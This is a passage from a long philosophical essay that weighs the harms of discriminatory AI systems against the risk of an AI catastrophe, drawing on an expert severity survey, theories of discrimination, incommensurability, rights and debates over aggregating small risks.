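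Another expert gave discrimination a 70 percent chance of causing substantial harm, a 30 percent chance of causing severe harm, and no chance of becoming catastrophic, because companies are adopting biased systems for hiring, credit and criminal justice faster than anyone is adding safeguards. In the severe case, whole groups might be shut out of jobs, housing or health care, with each loss making the next more likely.

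A third expert, commenting on unequal performance, described formulas that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some of these overestimate kidney function in certain groups, whose members then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The expert supposed that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, but asked what the alternative would be. If it were an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover, abandoning the formula might not save them.

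### What a "catastrophic" rating means

An expert could rate discrimination as catastrophic without expecting anyone to die. They could reach the top level through the financial column alone, as the first expert nearly did, or by imagining worldwide oppression. Someone rating weapons would more naturally think of deaths, so the two percentages can refer to very different events.

The entries in a row are also not necessarily equally bad, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial column has a similar problem. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes a loss of $100 billion as bad as 10,000 deaths, but the same row lists one million deaths. The column also has no level for a loss of $50 billion. This gap appeared when the researchers raised the threshold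 for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, after people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

A more serious difficulty is that the scale stops at one million deaths. A disaster that killed 1.1 million people and one that killed all eight billion would both score 5, yet the argument from scale depends on the difference between them. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths gave AI a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of reaching it by 2030. The 21.5 percent figure for dangerous capabilities is more than 60 times the top of that range. Different people answered the two sets of questions, which may explain some of the gap, but the scale's lower death threshold and the other ways to reach its top level probably explain much of it.

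The average severity scores compress the differences further. For MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, researchers multiplied each severity level's number by its probability and added the results. This treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people, and another has an even chance of killing nobody or two million. Both score 3, although the second has an expected toll of one million deaths. The expert who ruled out a catastrophe from discrimination implicitly gave discrimination a score of 3.3, close to the panel's 3.49 for dangerous capabilities.

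The ratings for different risks also came from different groups of experts, since experts rated severity only in fields they said they knew. A hundred claimed expertise in unfair discrimination, 89 in unequal performance and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. People who have spent years on a problem may be especially worried about it, which could explain some of the similarity between the ratings. The experts were not chosen for their record as forecasters.

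When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, each risk was picked by fewer than 27 percent of them, and the risks ranked differently than they did by severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale did not fully capture.

The survey is reasonable evidence that many specialists think discriminatory AI could do very grave harm. It does not show how many cases of discrimination are as bad as one death, because the researchers had to decide this themselves when they wrote the table. In the paper, they ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and do not claim to know.

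### Is discrimination wrong because it harms people?

The political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a theory that could allow unfair treatment and death to be measured on one scale. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), he argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off. Someone who loses a job because of a biased model may lose income, health and later opportunities, and analysts can estimate those losses much as they do for an illness.

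Lippert-Rasmussen also gives more weight to losses to people who are already badly off. That would raise the total for unfair AI, whose victims are often poor. But a catastrophe would kill many poor people too, and in the life-year example, losses to the victims of unfair AI would have to count more than 64 times as much as losses to those killed to reverse the ranking.

The usual objection is that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. Suppose a landlord's software rejects a woman because of her race, and the next day she finds a better apartment at a lower rent. She never learns why she was rejected. The landlord has left her no worse off, yet most people would say he wronged her.

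A defender of the harm-based view can reply that rules like the landlord's usually hurt people, which is reason enough to ban them. This explains what is wrong with the rule but not what complaint this woman has. The defender can also reply that losing a fair chance is a harm in itself, however things turn out. That gives her a complaint, but it counts as harm something other than how well her life goes, and it is hard to say how many life-years a fair chance is worth.

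### Is it wrong because it shows disrespect?

Other philosophers start from cases like the landlord's. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that wrongful discrimination demeans people, that is, treats them as less than the moral equals of others. In her view, whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning and on the power of the person doing it, so an act can be demeaning without any hostile intention. Seating pupils by race may cause them no more inconvenience than seating them by surname, but given the history of segregation, only seating by race demeans some of them.

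Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), looks instead at how the decision maker thinks. In his account, a person fails to respect someone by giving too little weight to their interests, or by ignoring the ways they have shaped their own life, as a recruiter does when seeing an applicant only as a typical member of a group.

These theories apply differently to AI systems. On Hellman's view, the Dutch tax authority could demean a family by using citizenship in scoring it, even if officials examined the family's application, found nothing wrong and took no money. Eidelson's theory applies less directly, because software has no attitude toward anyone. The disrespect would have to come from the officials who chose the system or kept using it after they knew what it did.

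The American health score is a harder case for both Hellman and Eidelson. It did not use race, and nobody appears to have intended any disrespect, yet it may have kept far more people from getting the help they needed. Hellman later argued in an essay on indirect discrimination (2018) that people also have a duty not to compound earlier injustices. A hospital breaks that duty if it gives Black patients less help because past unfairness kept their medical spending low. This extends her theory to the health score, but the same verdict follows more simply from the harm-based view. Discrimination can plausibly be wrong for both reasons, and neither Hellman nor Eidelson denies that it also does harm.

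If discrimination is wrong partly because it treats people as inferiors, a total of life-years leaves out part of the wrong. Suppose two people each lose a month's pay, one because of a typing error and the other because a model gave her a lower score for her nationality. They have lost the same amount, but only the second can complain of being treated as an inferior. An analyst could count her loss twice to reflect this, but this view gives no basis for choosing two over ten, and a wrong that caused no loss would still add nothing to the total.

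The disrespect involved in unfair treatment doesn't by itself make fairness a higher priority than preventing catastrophe, because an AI catastrophe could involve disrespect on an enormous scale as well as death. If a company's managers believe that their product has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and they build it anyway, they too are giving other people's interests far too little weight.

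### Comparison without a common unit

Philosophers call two things incommensurable when no common measure applies to them. Joseph Raz defines the term more strictly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calling two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

A simple way to test whether someone thinks two harms are equally bad is to make one slightly worse. Suppose someone judges that neither is worse when a biased system wrongly denies housing to 1,000 people and an accident kills one person. Now suppose the system denies housing to 1,001 people. If the two harms had been exactly equally bad, the extra victim would make the housing case worse than the death. Someone who still says that neither is worse did not think the original harms were equal.

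Raz adds that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it. A person who would give up a friend for a large enough payment is a poor friend. Equal treatment may be similar. If officials were willing to treat some citizens as inferiors whenever the benefit was large enough, those citizens could fairly say that the officials had never regarded them as equals.

Things can be compared without a common unit, as the philosopher Ruth Chang pointed out in her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997). People can judge that Mozart was more creative than a talentless painter without any unit of creativity. Likewise, an insulting label in a photo album is obviously less bad than the deaths of 300 million people.

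Chang also offers an argument that can extend such easy comparisons to hard ones. It starts with the photo label, and the unfairness gets slightly worse at each step until it becomes decades of apartheid-like rule over an entire country. If a small change can never turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, the last case must be comparable with the 300 million deaths too. The assumption about small changes is the weak point, because many small steps can add up to a large difference, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time.

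Chang says two things may be "on a par" when neither is better and they aren't equal. She regards this as a fourth way for things to compare. If two things are on a par, a person who can't rank them hasn't necessarily overlooked anything and may reasonably choose either.

The argument from scale depends on how many times worse a catastrophe would be than unfair AI. Even a clear ranking of the two would not show whether a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe is worse than the near-certainty of unfair AI.

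Economists put numbers on such judgments by asking people what risks they would accept. Suppose a minister could end all unfair treatment by AI for ten years, but only by accepting some added chance of an AI catastrophe. She would agree if the added chance were 1 in a billion and refuse if it were 1 in 100. If she could name the exact chance at which she would be indifferent, that would be her break-even probability, and she would have found it without using life-years.

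If the two harms are incommensurable, she may find only a range. She might, for example, agree to any risk below 1 in 100,000, refuse any above 1 in 1,000, and have no settled answer in between. The expert panel's forecast for an AI catastrophe, about 0.8 percent a decade, is well above that range, so she should regard the danger of catastrophe as worse. The skeptical group's figure, about 1 in 6,400 a decade, falls inside the range, so the comparison has no answer for someone who accepts that figure. Incommensurability therefore makes the argument from scale less precise but doesn't always defeat it. Its effect depends on how wide the range is, and people who put a very high value on equal treatment could have a range that includes the panel's forecast as well.

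### Rights as limits on trade-offs

Some people object to any such comparison because they think everyone has a right not to suffer discrimination. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, gave the best-known account of such rights in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He compared them to trumps in a card game. If a person has a right to something, a government may not take it away merely because most people would be better off. He thought the most basic right was to equal concern and respect, which need not mean an equal share of everything.

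On this view, the government had no right to take the money it collected through Robodebt, so it could not have justified the scheme by spending the proceeds on vaccine research, even if the research would have saved more life-years than the scheme's victims lost.

The same principle limits what governments may do to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose officials could slightly reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic by using software to bar everyone of a certain ethnic origin from working in biology laboratories. The ban might save many lives in expectation, but it would treat thousands of innocent scientists as suspects, and a defender of rights would tell the officials to find another way.

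But Dworkin did not think that rights were absolute. He allowed that a government might override one to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe. He did not say how probable the catastrophe would have to be, and that threshold is what is in dispute with AI. If any chance were enough, officials could override almost any right, which is the problem of Pascal's mugging again. If they had to be nearly certain, they could do little about a danger that might come without clear warning. A sensible rule would also require that the measure be likely to work and that no fairer one would do as well. The laboratory ban would probably meet neither requirement, because officials could check the background of every applicant instead.

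Rights also limit a government's own actions more strictly than its choices about what to fund. A health ministry that spends its last $10 million on pandemic defenses, and so cannot pay for audits of private hiring software, has not discriminated against anyone. Job applicants may have a right to the state's protection, but so do the people a pandemic would kill. The state can't give either group unlimited protection, so appealing to rights does not settle how to divide the money.

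### When a budget forces the choice

Defenders of the argument from scale reply that budgets are limited, so governments have to choose between the two problems whether or not a common unit exists. They argue that governments put a relative value on the two harms when they choose, and that it would be better to do so openly.

Governments put a price on unfair treatment when they compensate people for it. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the minimum payment that the Dutch government promised each victim of the benefits scandal equals about four months of healthy life. Michigan's settlement, about $500 for each person its software may have falsely accused, equals about two days. Some of the difference reflects how much worse the Dutch families suffered. But the sums also depend on politics and on what lawyers could negotiate, so they are poor evidence of how bad the wrongs were.

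A choice between two harms does not prove that a common unit for measuring them existed beforehand. Parents who can afford treatment for only one of two sick children have to choose, but their decision doesn't reveal how much each child is worth, since they might have tossed a coin. Similarly, a ministry may fund pandemic defenses this year simply because it had a good proposal for them.

The reply is stronger when a government makes many such choices. Suppose one department can spend $10 million either to save two lives or to prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals of housing, and it saves the lives. A second department can spend the same sum either to save two lives or to prevent 200 refusals, and it prevents the refusals. Together they save two lives and prevent 200 refusals. The opposite choices would also have saved two lives but would have prevented 1,000 refusals. Because the departments valued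 the two harms inconsistently, 800 more people were wrongly refused housing and no more lives were saved.

That is a good reason for a government to use a single exchange rate when it divides money between programs, even if its officials believe that lives and fair treatment have no common measure. It isn't a reason to prefer any particular rate, since the departments in this example would avoid the waste whether they all treated one life as equal to 200 refusals or to 400. A government can also decide to guarantee some protections, such as a person's right to contest a decision, and apply the rate only to the money left after paying for them. People who favor such guarantees have to accept that some people may die whom the money could have saved.

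The argument from budgets also applies only when fairness competes for money. Finding a biased system or building a better one often costs money, but ending an unlawful scheme may cost less than continuing it. If the Australian government had stopped Robodebt when public criticism began in 2016, it would have had far fewer people to repay and might have avoided much of the roughly A$587 million in settlements that followed.

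## Can small risks to many people outweigh a grave wrong to a few?

Adding up expected harm turns a tiny loss to each of a billion people into one large loss, which can outweigh the ruin of a few. Philosophers call this aggregation, and some think it is often wrong. Their objection can favor the victims of unfair AI, because a catastrophe is only a possibility and each person may face only a small risk of dying in it. If the catastrophe were certain, the objection would seem to support preventing it, because death is far worse than most fairness harms.

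### Whether the numbers count

The philosopher John Taurek started the modern dispute with his 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?* If he could save either one stranger or fifty, Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. He didn't think the larger number mattered in itself.

Part of Taurek's case rests on what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructed it with a choice between saving one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Taurek thought the arm's owner would be allowed to save his arm instead of the other person's life. He also assumed that an outsider has the same duty as the owner, so the outsider has no duty to save the life either. Parfit challenged that assumption because the owner may have a special permission to protect his own body, which an outsider lacks.

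Few philosophers accept Taurek's coin toss, but many share a narrower worry, which T. M. Scanlon illustrated in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones, a technician at a television station, is trapped against exposed wires and getting very painful shocks. Freeing him requires interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon thought the station should free Jones no matter how many millions are watching.

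His explanation is a moral theory called contractualism, on which an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. People may object to an act only on their own behalf. Jones can complain of agony, and each viewer can complain of missing ten minutes of football. The viewers can't combine their complaints, because nobody suffers the combined loss.

Numbers can still matter when the individual complaints are equally serious. If a rescuer could save either one person or two others and saved the one, the second of the two could object that the rescuer had acted as if the second person weren't there. A contractualist therefore doesn't have to toss a coin to decide whether to prevent one death or 800 million. Scanlon has since become less confident in his theory, writing in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that it may have been a mistake to develop a specific moral theory from the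 idea of justifiability, though he still finds the idea appealing.

### Which losses count beside a death

Most philosophers who resist aggregation accept some of it. They would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but they would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends limited aggregation, a principle that gives both results. Under this principle, a rescuer adds up only relevant claims, meaning those strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

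Frances Kamm, who developed an earlier version, thought that weighing a trivial loss against someone's life was disrespectful to that person. On Voorhoeve's test, a loss is irrelevant to a stranger's death if the person facing it would have a duty to accept it to save the stranger. For example, people have a duty to put up with a headache to save a life, but not to give up both legs.

If we set risk aside, the test is easy to apply to unfair AI. Someone would have a duty to give up a loan to save a stranger's life, so no number of wrongly refused loans can outweigh one death. But a person would probably have no duty to spend ten years in prison or lose custody of their children to save a stranger, so enough cases of wrongful imprisonment could outweigh a death.

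This approach gives the harms of unfair AI less weight than ordinary addition does. The victims in the earlier example lost 5 million life-years in total, but because each lost only about 18 days, none of their losses would count when compared with a single certain death. Even the gravest wrongs would have to be extremely common to outweigh a catastrophe that was certain to kill 800 million people.

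### Two ways to count a risk

In practice, nobody gets to stop a catastrophe that is certain to happen. Safety research and pandemic defenses only lower the chance of one.

Suppose a government can afford one of two programs. The first would rescue 100 families who were wrongly accused by fraud-detection software and are otherwise almost certain to lose their homes and custody of their children. The second would cut the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. Each person would have a 1-in-10 chance of dying in such an event, so the program would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Across eight billion people, that would prevent 80,000 deaths in expectation, or 800 for every family the first program would rescue.

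Someone who rejects full aggregation has to decide how to measure each person's claim to be helped. The claim can be measured ex ante, by the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by how the person actually ends up.

In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), the philosopher Emma Curran illustrates the difference between judging people's claims ex ante, by the risk each person faces, and ex post, by what actually happens. A doctor has five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease, and nobody knows which. One dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces only a 1-in-5 risk. Ex post, the claims are equal, because one person will die whatever the doctor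 chooses.

In the government's choice, each person's ex ante claim to the catastrophe program is very weak. If a person who dies loses 40 years of life, a 1-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of death is worth about three and a half hours. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) cites a rate of one fatal injury per ten million American car trips, so the reduction roughly equals the risk of 100 trips. Most people would say that someone has a duty to take that much risk to save a family from ruin. If they are right, the eight billion claims are irrelevant, and the government should rescue the families.

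The event will either kill 800 million people or not happen. No possible outcome has 80,000 deaths, so the ex post view doesn't support the objection that the government would be abandoning 80,000 people who will die.

### Curran's argument

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) builds an argument against longtermism on this point. It describes a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would help a country of 100 million people, each of whom faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. It would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation.

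Judged ex ante (before the outcomes are known), each patient has a claim to be saved from almost certain death, while each citizen has a claim to have their risk reduced by one in two million. Curran argues that the citizens' claims are too weak to be relevant. In a parallel case, a man who sees a child choking across a road would be wrong not to cross and help, even though he would run a tiny risk of being hit by a car.

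Ex post, the answer depends on whether the risks are independent. If each citizen had a separate one-in-a-million risk, about 100 people would die without the research and about 50 with it. The philanthropist could tell the ten patients that he was almost sure to save more people than he was letting die. In a catastrophe, however, the risks are linked, so either everyone in the country dies or nobody does. Each of the 100 million possible deaths is then discounted by 99.99995 percent, the probability that the research makes no difference. The philanthropist would have to tell the patients that he was letting them die and almost certainly saving nobody.

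The same method gives stronger claims in the government's choice. The event would kill 800 million people, and the program has a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing it, so each possible death gets a ten-thousandth of its full weight. This is ten times the weight of the ex ante claims, but still worth only about a day and a half of life. A duty to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for a stranger's family is less obvious than a duty to accept a 1-in-100,000 risk, but on Curran's approach people probably still have one.

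An opponent could avoid this result by judging relevance before discounting for probability. One death is plainly relevant to another, so the philanthropist could first decide that all the claims count, then discount them for probability and add them up. Curran replies that this rule would forbid almost everything. For example, a new flight path might save time for many passengers but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. A delay is irrelevant to a death, so if relevance were judged first, no number of passengers could justify the route.

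### When the people at risk are alive today

Curran criticizes work on behalf of people in the far future, but much of the argument also applies to people alive now, such as the citizens in the AI example. The strength of their claims still depends on how much the research changes each person's risk, and their risks are still linked.

Curran expects the change in risk to be tiny because nobody can predictably control events thousands of years away. That reason applies less well to near-term risks. A government trying to prevent an engineered pandemic in the next decade also faces uncertainty, but it can test whether protective equipment works. The size of the claims held by people alive today therefore depends on how well particular measures work, which philosophy can't settle in advance.

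Curran discusses a closer comparison in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing a city's 10 million inhabitants. A government can either remove the danger or pay for treatment that will save one dying man, Donald. Removing the danger prevents 5,000 deaths in expectation, but each inhabitant can claim only a 1-in-2,000 reduction in risk. Under strict contractualism, the government should save Donald, which Curran accepts is hard to believe.

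One response is to judge a whole program of disaster prevention instead of a single project. A country that protects many towns from floods and volcanoes can expect to save lives eventually, even if no single project is likely to. Some measures, such as earthquake-resistant building, are also known to work when a disaster comes. Their chance of saving someone grows over time, because the longer they are in place, the more likely a disaster is to happen. Curran thinks work on far-future catastrophes usually lacks these advantages.

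Suppose pandemic defenses cut the yearly chance of another pandemic as bad as Covid-19 from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. Over 50 years, they would have about a 1-in-10 chance of preventing at least one. Few people would say that someone has a duty to run a 1-in-10 risk of death to save a stranger's family from ruin, so on limited aggregation the claims of people the defenses might save could count and add up. A similar case for research on controlling superintelligent AI is weaker, because nobody knows whether the research would work when needed.

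Curran points out that judging whole programs could justify a useless project because it is grouped with effective ones. Officials would still need to ask what each project adds.

### Malaria nets before either cause

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies similar reasoning to charity. The research group compares work against human extinction with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets in poor countries. It argues in three steps that contractualists should prefer the nets:

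1. It is better to prevent a few grave harms than any number of tiny ones.
2. The same goes for risks, so a large reduction in one person's risk of death can outweigh tiny reductions for any number of others.
3. Bed nets greatly reduce some people's risk of death, while work against extinction reduces everyone's risk only slightly.

Rethink Priorities illustrates the second step with a case in which Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths in expectation, while helping Amy would prevent only half a death. But on the ex ante view, Amy probably has the stronger claim.

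The third step is less secure. Rethink Priorities concedes that a donor usually pays for bed nets for people in a large region, few of whom would have died of malaria, rather than giving a net to a child who would otherwise die. The nets may reduce each person's risk by a fairly small amount, though still by more than most work against extinction could.

Much fairness work also spreads its benefits thinly. The illustrative program that cut unfair outcomes by 10 percent saved 500,000 life-years among 200 million people, or about 22 hours each over a decade. The 0.01-point cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth only three and a half hours each, but to eight billion people, for a total of 3.2 million life-years, more than six times as much. A strict contractualist would compare the individual claims and choose the fairness program. Limited aggregation probably favors reducing the risk of catastrophe.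 The smaller claims count on that view because nobody has a duty to give up three and a half hours of life to save a stranger 22.

The argument from strong individual claims therefore supports rescuing particular people from ruin much more than it supports audits of hiring software. It also doesn't always favor victims of injustice. Rethink Priorities describes a case in which Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save a stranger, Carl, from a slow and agonizing death. Ann has a claim of justice against Bill, but he should save Carl. By the same reasoning, a donor who wants to answer the strongest claims might buy bed nets instead of funding AI safety or AI fairness.

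### Deaths without names

The main objection to ex ante claims is that they give too little weight to large groups whose members each face a small risk. Francis imagines a lottery that will kill 800 people chosen at random from eight million New Yorkers. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000, so on the ex ante view the rescuer should save Ted and let the 800 die.

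Considering only people's ex ante claims, which depend on the risk each person faces beforehand, leads to conclusions that are very hard to accept, including about unfair AI. Suppose a faulty medical algorithm will certainly kill 800 of eight million patients, but nobody can say which ones. Each patient faces only a 1 in 10,000 risk, so a health ministry that considered only ex ante claims would leave the algorithm running and spend the money for fixing it on saving one identified patient.

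Some contractualists respond that claims are only one part of morality, and that the good of saving more lives can override them. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, the philosopher Seth Lazar calls this a dead end. If the total good can override a claim, then enough headaches can override a death, which is the result these philosophers wanted to avoid.

The ex post view handles the lottery well, since 800 people will certainly die if the rescuer saves Ted. But it has trouble with ordinary risks. A vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious disease may be in every child's interest even if it carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. The vaccine would kill about 100 children, and on a strict ex post view each of them has a complaint that outweighs the benefit to any other child. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that almost all unintended harm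 comes from everyday activities that, like vaccination, put others at some risk. No workable rule for such activities can avoid trading a serious risk to one person against small benefits to many.

Francis and Lazar each propose a mixed view. Francis argues that a small risk of death should always count when weighed against a certain death. A rescuer should therefore remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers die, which prevents 800 deaths in expectation, rather than save 100 Texans. Francis also thinks that people may drive a friend with a broken finger to the hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. To allow for both judgments, Francis distinguishes several senses in which a claim can be strong.

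Lazar asks how much risk a person could have a duty to bear to prevent a bad expected outcome. In one example, terrorists plan to attack a subway station and an airport. Each attack would kill 100 people on average, but more people pass through the station, so each person there faces a smaller risk. Lazar thinks a rescuer should be willing to take about the same risk to stop either attack.

On both views, the 80,000 expected deaths would count in the government's choice and very probably outweigh the ruin of 100 families. Curran would object that 80,000 is only an average, since the program will almost certainly save nobody. The disagreement is over whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving 800 million people is as strong a reason to act as saving 80,000 people for certain.

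Curran's objection is a good reason to be honest with the families about what the money is likely to achieve. It is less convincing as a rule for governments, because a government that followed it would neglect volcanoes and nuclear accidents whenever there was one more patient to treat. Curran doesn't treat the objection as decisive either, and the 2025 article ends by suggesting that perhaps no moral theory can both protect individuals from aggregation and permit work on catastrophic risks.

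### Horton's case for always adding up

In *Always Aggregate* (2018), the philosopher Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation fails even without risk, because it faces what he calls a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, uses hospital wards to explain the problem.

Suppose that five lost limbs outweigh one death, and that 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. Suppose also that no number of lost fingers carries any weight against a death. A hospital that can treat only one of two wards should then treat five patients who will each lose a limb rather than one who will die. Another hospital with the same constraint should treat 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger rather than 100 who will become paraplegic.

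Now the hospital merges the wards and can treat either the limb and finger patients or the dying patient and the future paraplegics. The earlier decisions suggest treating the limb and finger patients. But the dying patient has a stronger claim than the 1,000 finger patients, and the 100 future paraplegics have a stronger claim than the five limb patients. Which group has the better case therefore depends on how the hospital pairs the patients.

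Hart agrees that no version of limited aggregation can escape this, but denies that it is a reason to reject the view, because things often have a different value in combination. A football team with individually better players can lose to a team that plays well together. But teammates affect one another's play, and patients in a merged ward don't obviously affect one another in a similar way, so the analogy alone doesn't remove the puzzle. In practice, a parliament that voted on fairness and pandemic programs one by one might reach a different result from one that voted on them as a package, even if both followed limited aggregation perfectly.

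In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses cases of risk to argue separately that no adequate partial view is possible. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the conflict also arises without risk, and that Horton relies on doubtful principles about how choices at different times should fit together. Full aggregation avoids these puzzles, but its supporters must accept that enough interrupted football matches would justify leaving Jones on the wires.

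### Larger reductions in risk

The verdict for the 100 families depends heavily on the 0.01 percentage points. If a program lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δ*p*, and the catastrophe would kill a share *f* of humanity, then

ex ante claim = Δ*p* × *f* × (value of a life), and ex post claim = Δ*p* × (value of a life).

The table shows how both claims grow, assuming again that death costs each victim 40 years.

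| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Share of humanity killed | Ex ante cut in each person's risk of death | Ex ante claim in time alive | Weight of each possible death, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 points | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 days | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 point | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days | 1 in 100 |
| 1 point | 100% | 1 in 100 | 5 months | 1 in 100 |
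| 5 points | 100% | 1 in 20 | 2 years | 1 in 20 |

The last row shows the effect of halving a 10 percent chance of extinction, which would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 20. A risk that large is serious for anyone, and few people would have a duty to accept it for a stranger's sake. Eight billion people would each have a claim serious enough to weigh against a family's ruin. Rethink Priorities concedes that contractualists should work on AI risk before global poverty if the danger is high enough and people can reduce it enough. But the group doubts that most people's estimates are that high, and notes that researchers commonly assume a project would cut the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points.

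Curran points out that the strength of a person's claim to help depends on how much the help would reduce their risk, so even someone facing a 10 percent risk of death has only a weak claim to research that would lower it to 9.99 percent. Hubinger's estimate therefore strengthens the claims of people alive today only if someone can find a way to reduce the risk substantially.

The size of the reduction also depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose 500 research grants would each cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and together by 5 points. If a foundation took the ex ante view and judged each grant separately, each grant would give everyone a claim worth 35 hours of life, and the foundation might reject all 500 in favor of families facing ruin. If it judged them as a single program, each person's claim would be worth two years, and the foundation might fund them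 all. Full aggregation avoids this inconsistency because the total benefit is the same either way.

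## Does it matter who suffers the harm and who does the ranking?

A total in life-years measures how much people lose, but not who caused the losses, who suffered them or who decided how to weigh them. Critics of ranking catastrophe first think all three matter. Some also argue that the ranking itself does harm, by insulting the victims of unfair AI or by giving powerful people an excuse.

### The duty to stop

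Many philosophers think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to prevent harm. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones, although five deaths are worse than one. By the same reasoning, an employer that knows its software unfairly rejects older applicants can't excuse itself by donating to pandemic research. It is wronging those applicants now and should stop, whichever problem is larger.

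This is a strong argument against the employer, but it gives other people little guidance on what to do first. A foundation that has never screened job applicants isn't wronging any of them. It has to choose between two ways of helping, and the stricter duty doesn't apply to either.

Duties not to harm also rarely conflict with other duties. A person can obey thousands of them at once by leaving people alone, while every duty to help takes time or money. The employer can switch off a biased tool and still donate to pandemic research, so it doesn't need to rank the two.

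Switching off the tool may not end the wrong, though. In the earlier hiring example, software wrongly rejected 2,000 applicants and recruiters would have wrongly rejected 3,000. The recruiters work for the employer, so the employer is responsible for the rejections either way. If it went back to recruiters, it would be harming 1,000 more people, not merely allowing them to suffer. A strict duty not to harm therefore gives it a reason to keep the software until it finds something fairer.

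### Is it wrong to build dangerous AI?

The same duty applies to companies that build systems they believe could kill people. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the conclusion. In a September 2026 WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, Timnit Gebru mocked companies that report that their models "went rogue," asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She said that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, and that builders need permits.

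Gebru made her comparison to criticize talk of doom, but it also supports people who fear a catastrophe. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10 percent chance of collapsing would have a duty to keep it closed, even if nobody had died on it yet.

Philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk is wrong when no harm follows. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a 100-chamber gun, spins it, points it at a sleeping neighbor and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her. Yet every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and few people think drivers wrong pedestrians on each trip. Drivers have a better excuse than the gunman because nearly everyone benefits from roads, the law limits how people drive, and insurers compensate the injured.

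An AI company could fall anywhere between the driver and the gunman. If its new model raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, as much as the government program in the earlier example lowered it, the added risk to each person is only about that of 100 car trips. But the company imposes that risk on eight billion people, most of whom never agreed to it. The expected toll is 80,000 deaths, and no insurer could pay for the catastrophe if it happened.

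The company can answer that the same people may benefit from its work. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), who are skeptical of warnings about extinction, make this point in *AI and the falling sky*. They note that AI has already helped researchers find two new antibiotics, and that slowing AI down could deprive people of similar benefits. Such benefits may justify a risk as small as that of 100 car trips, but they are a poor defense for a company whose own staff put the chance of extinction at 10 percent. Anyone who accepts Price's rule that worse failures must be less likely before people may ignore them will reject that defense.

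The duty not to harm therefore gives organizations a reason to deal with the harms and dangers they create before those created by others. For a welfare agency, that usually means fixing its own unfair systems first. A company that trains the most capable models has a strict duty to address both unfairness and the risk of catastrophe from its models.

### Priority to the worse off

Unfair AI often harms people who were already badly off. Robodebt billed welfare recipients, and the Los Angeles scoring system ranked homeless people. Jecker and colleagues also count people who are missing from AI training data among those harmed. In a 2018 report they cite, the World Economic Forum said that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people had no internet access, generated none.

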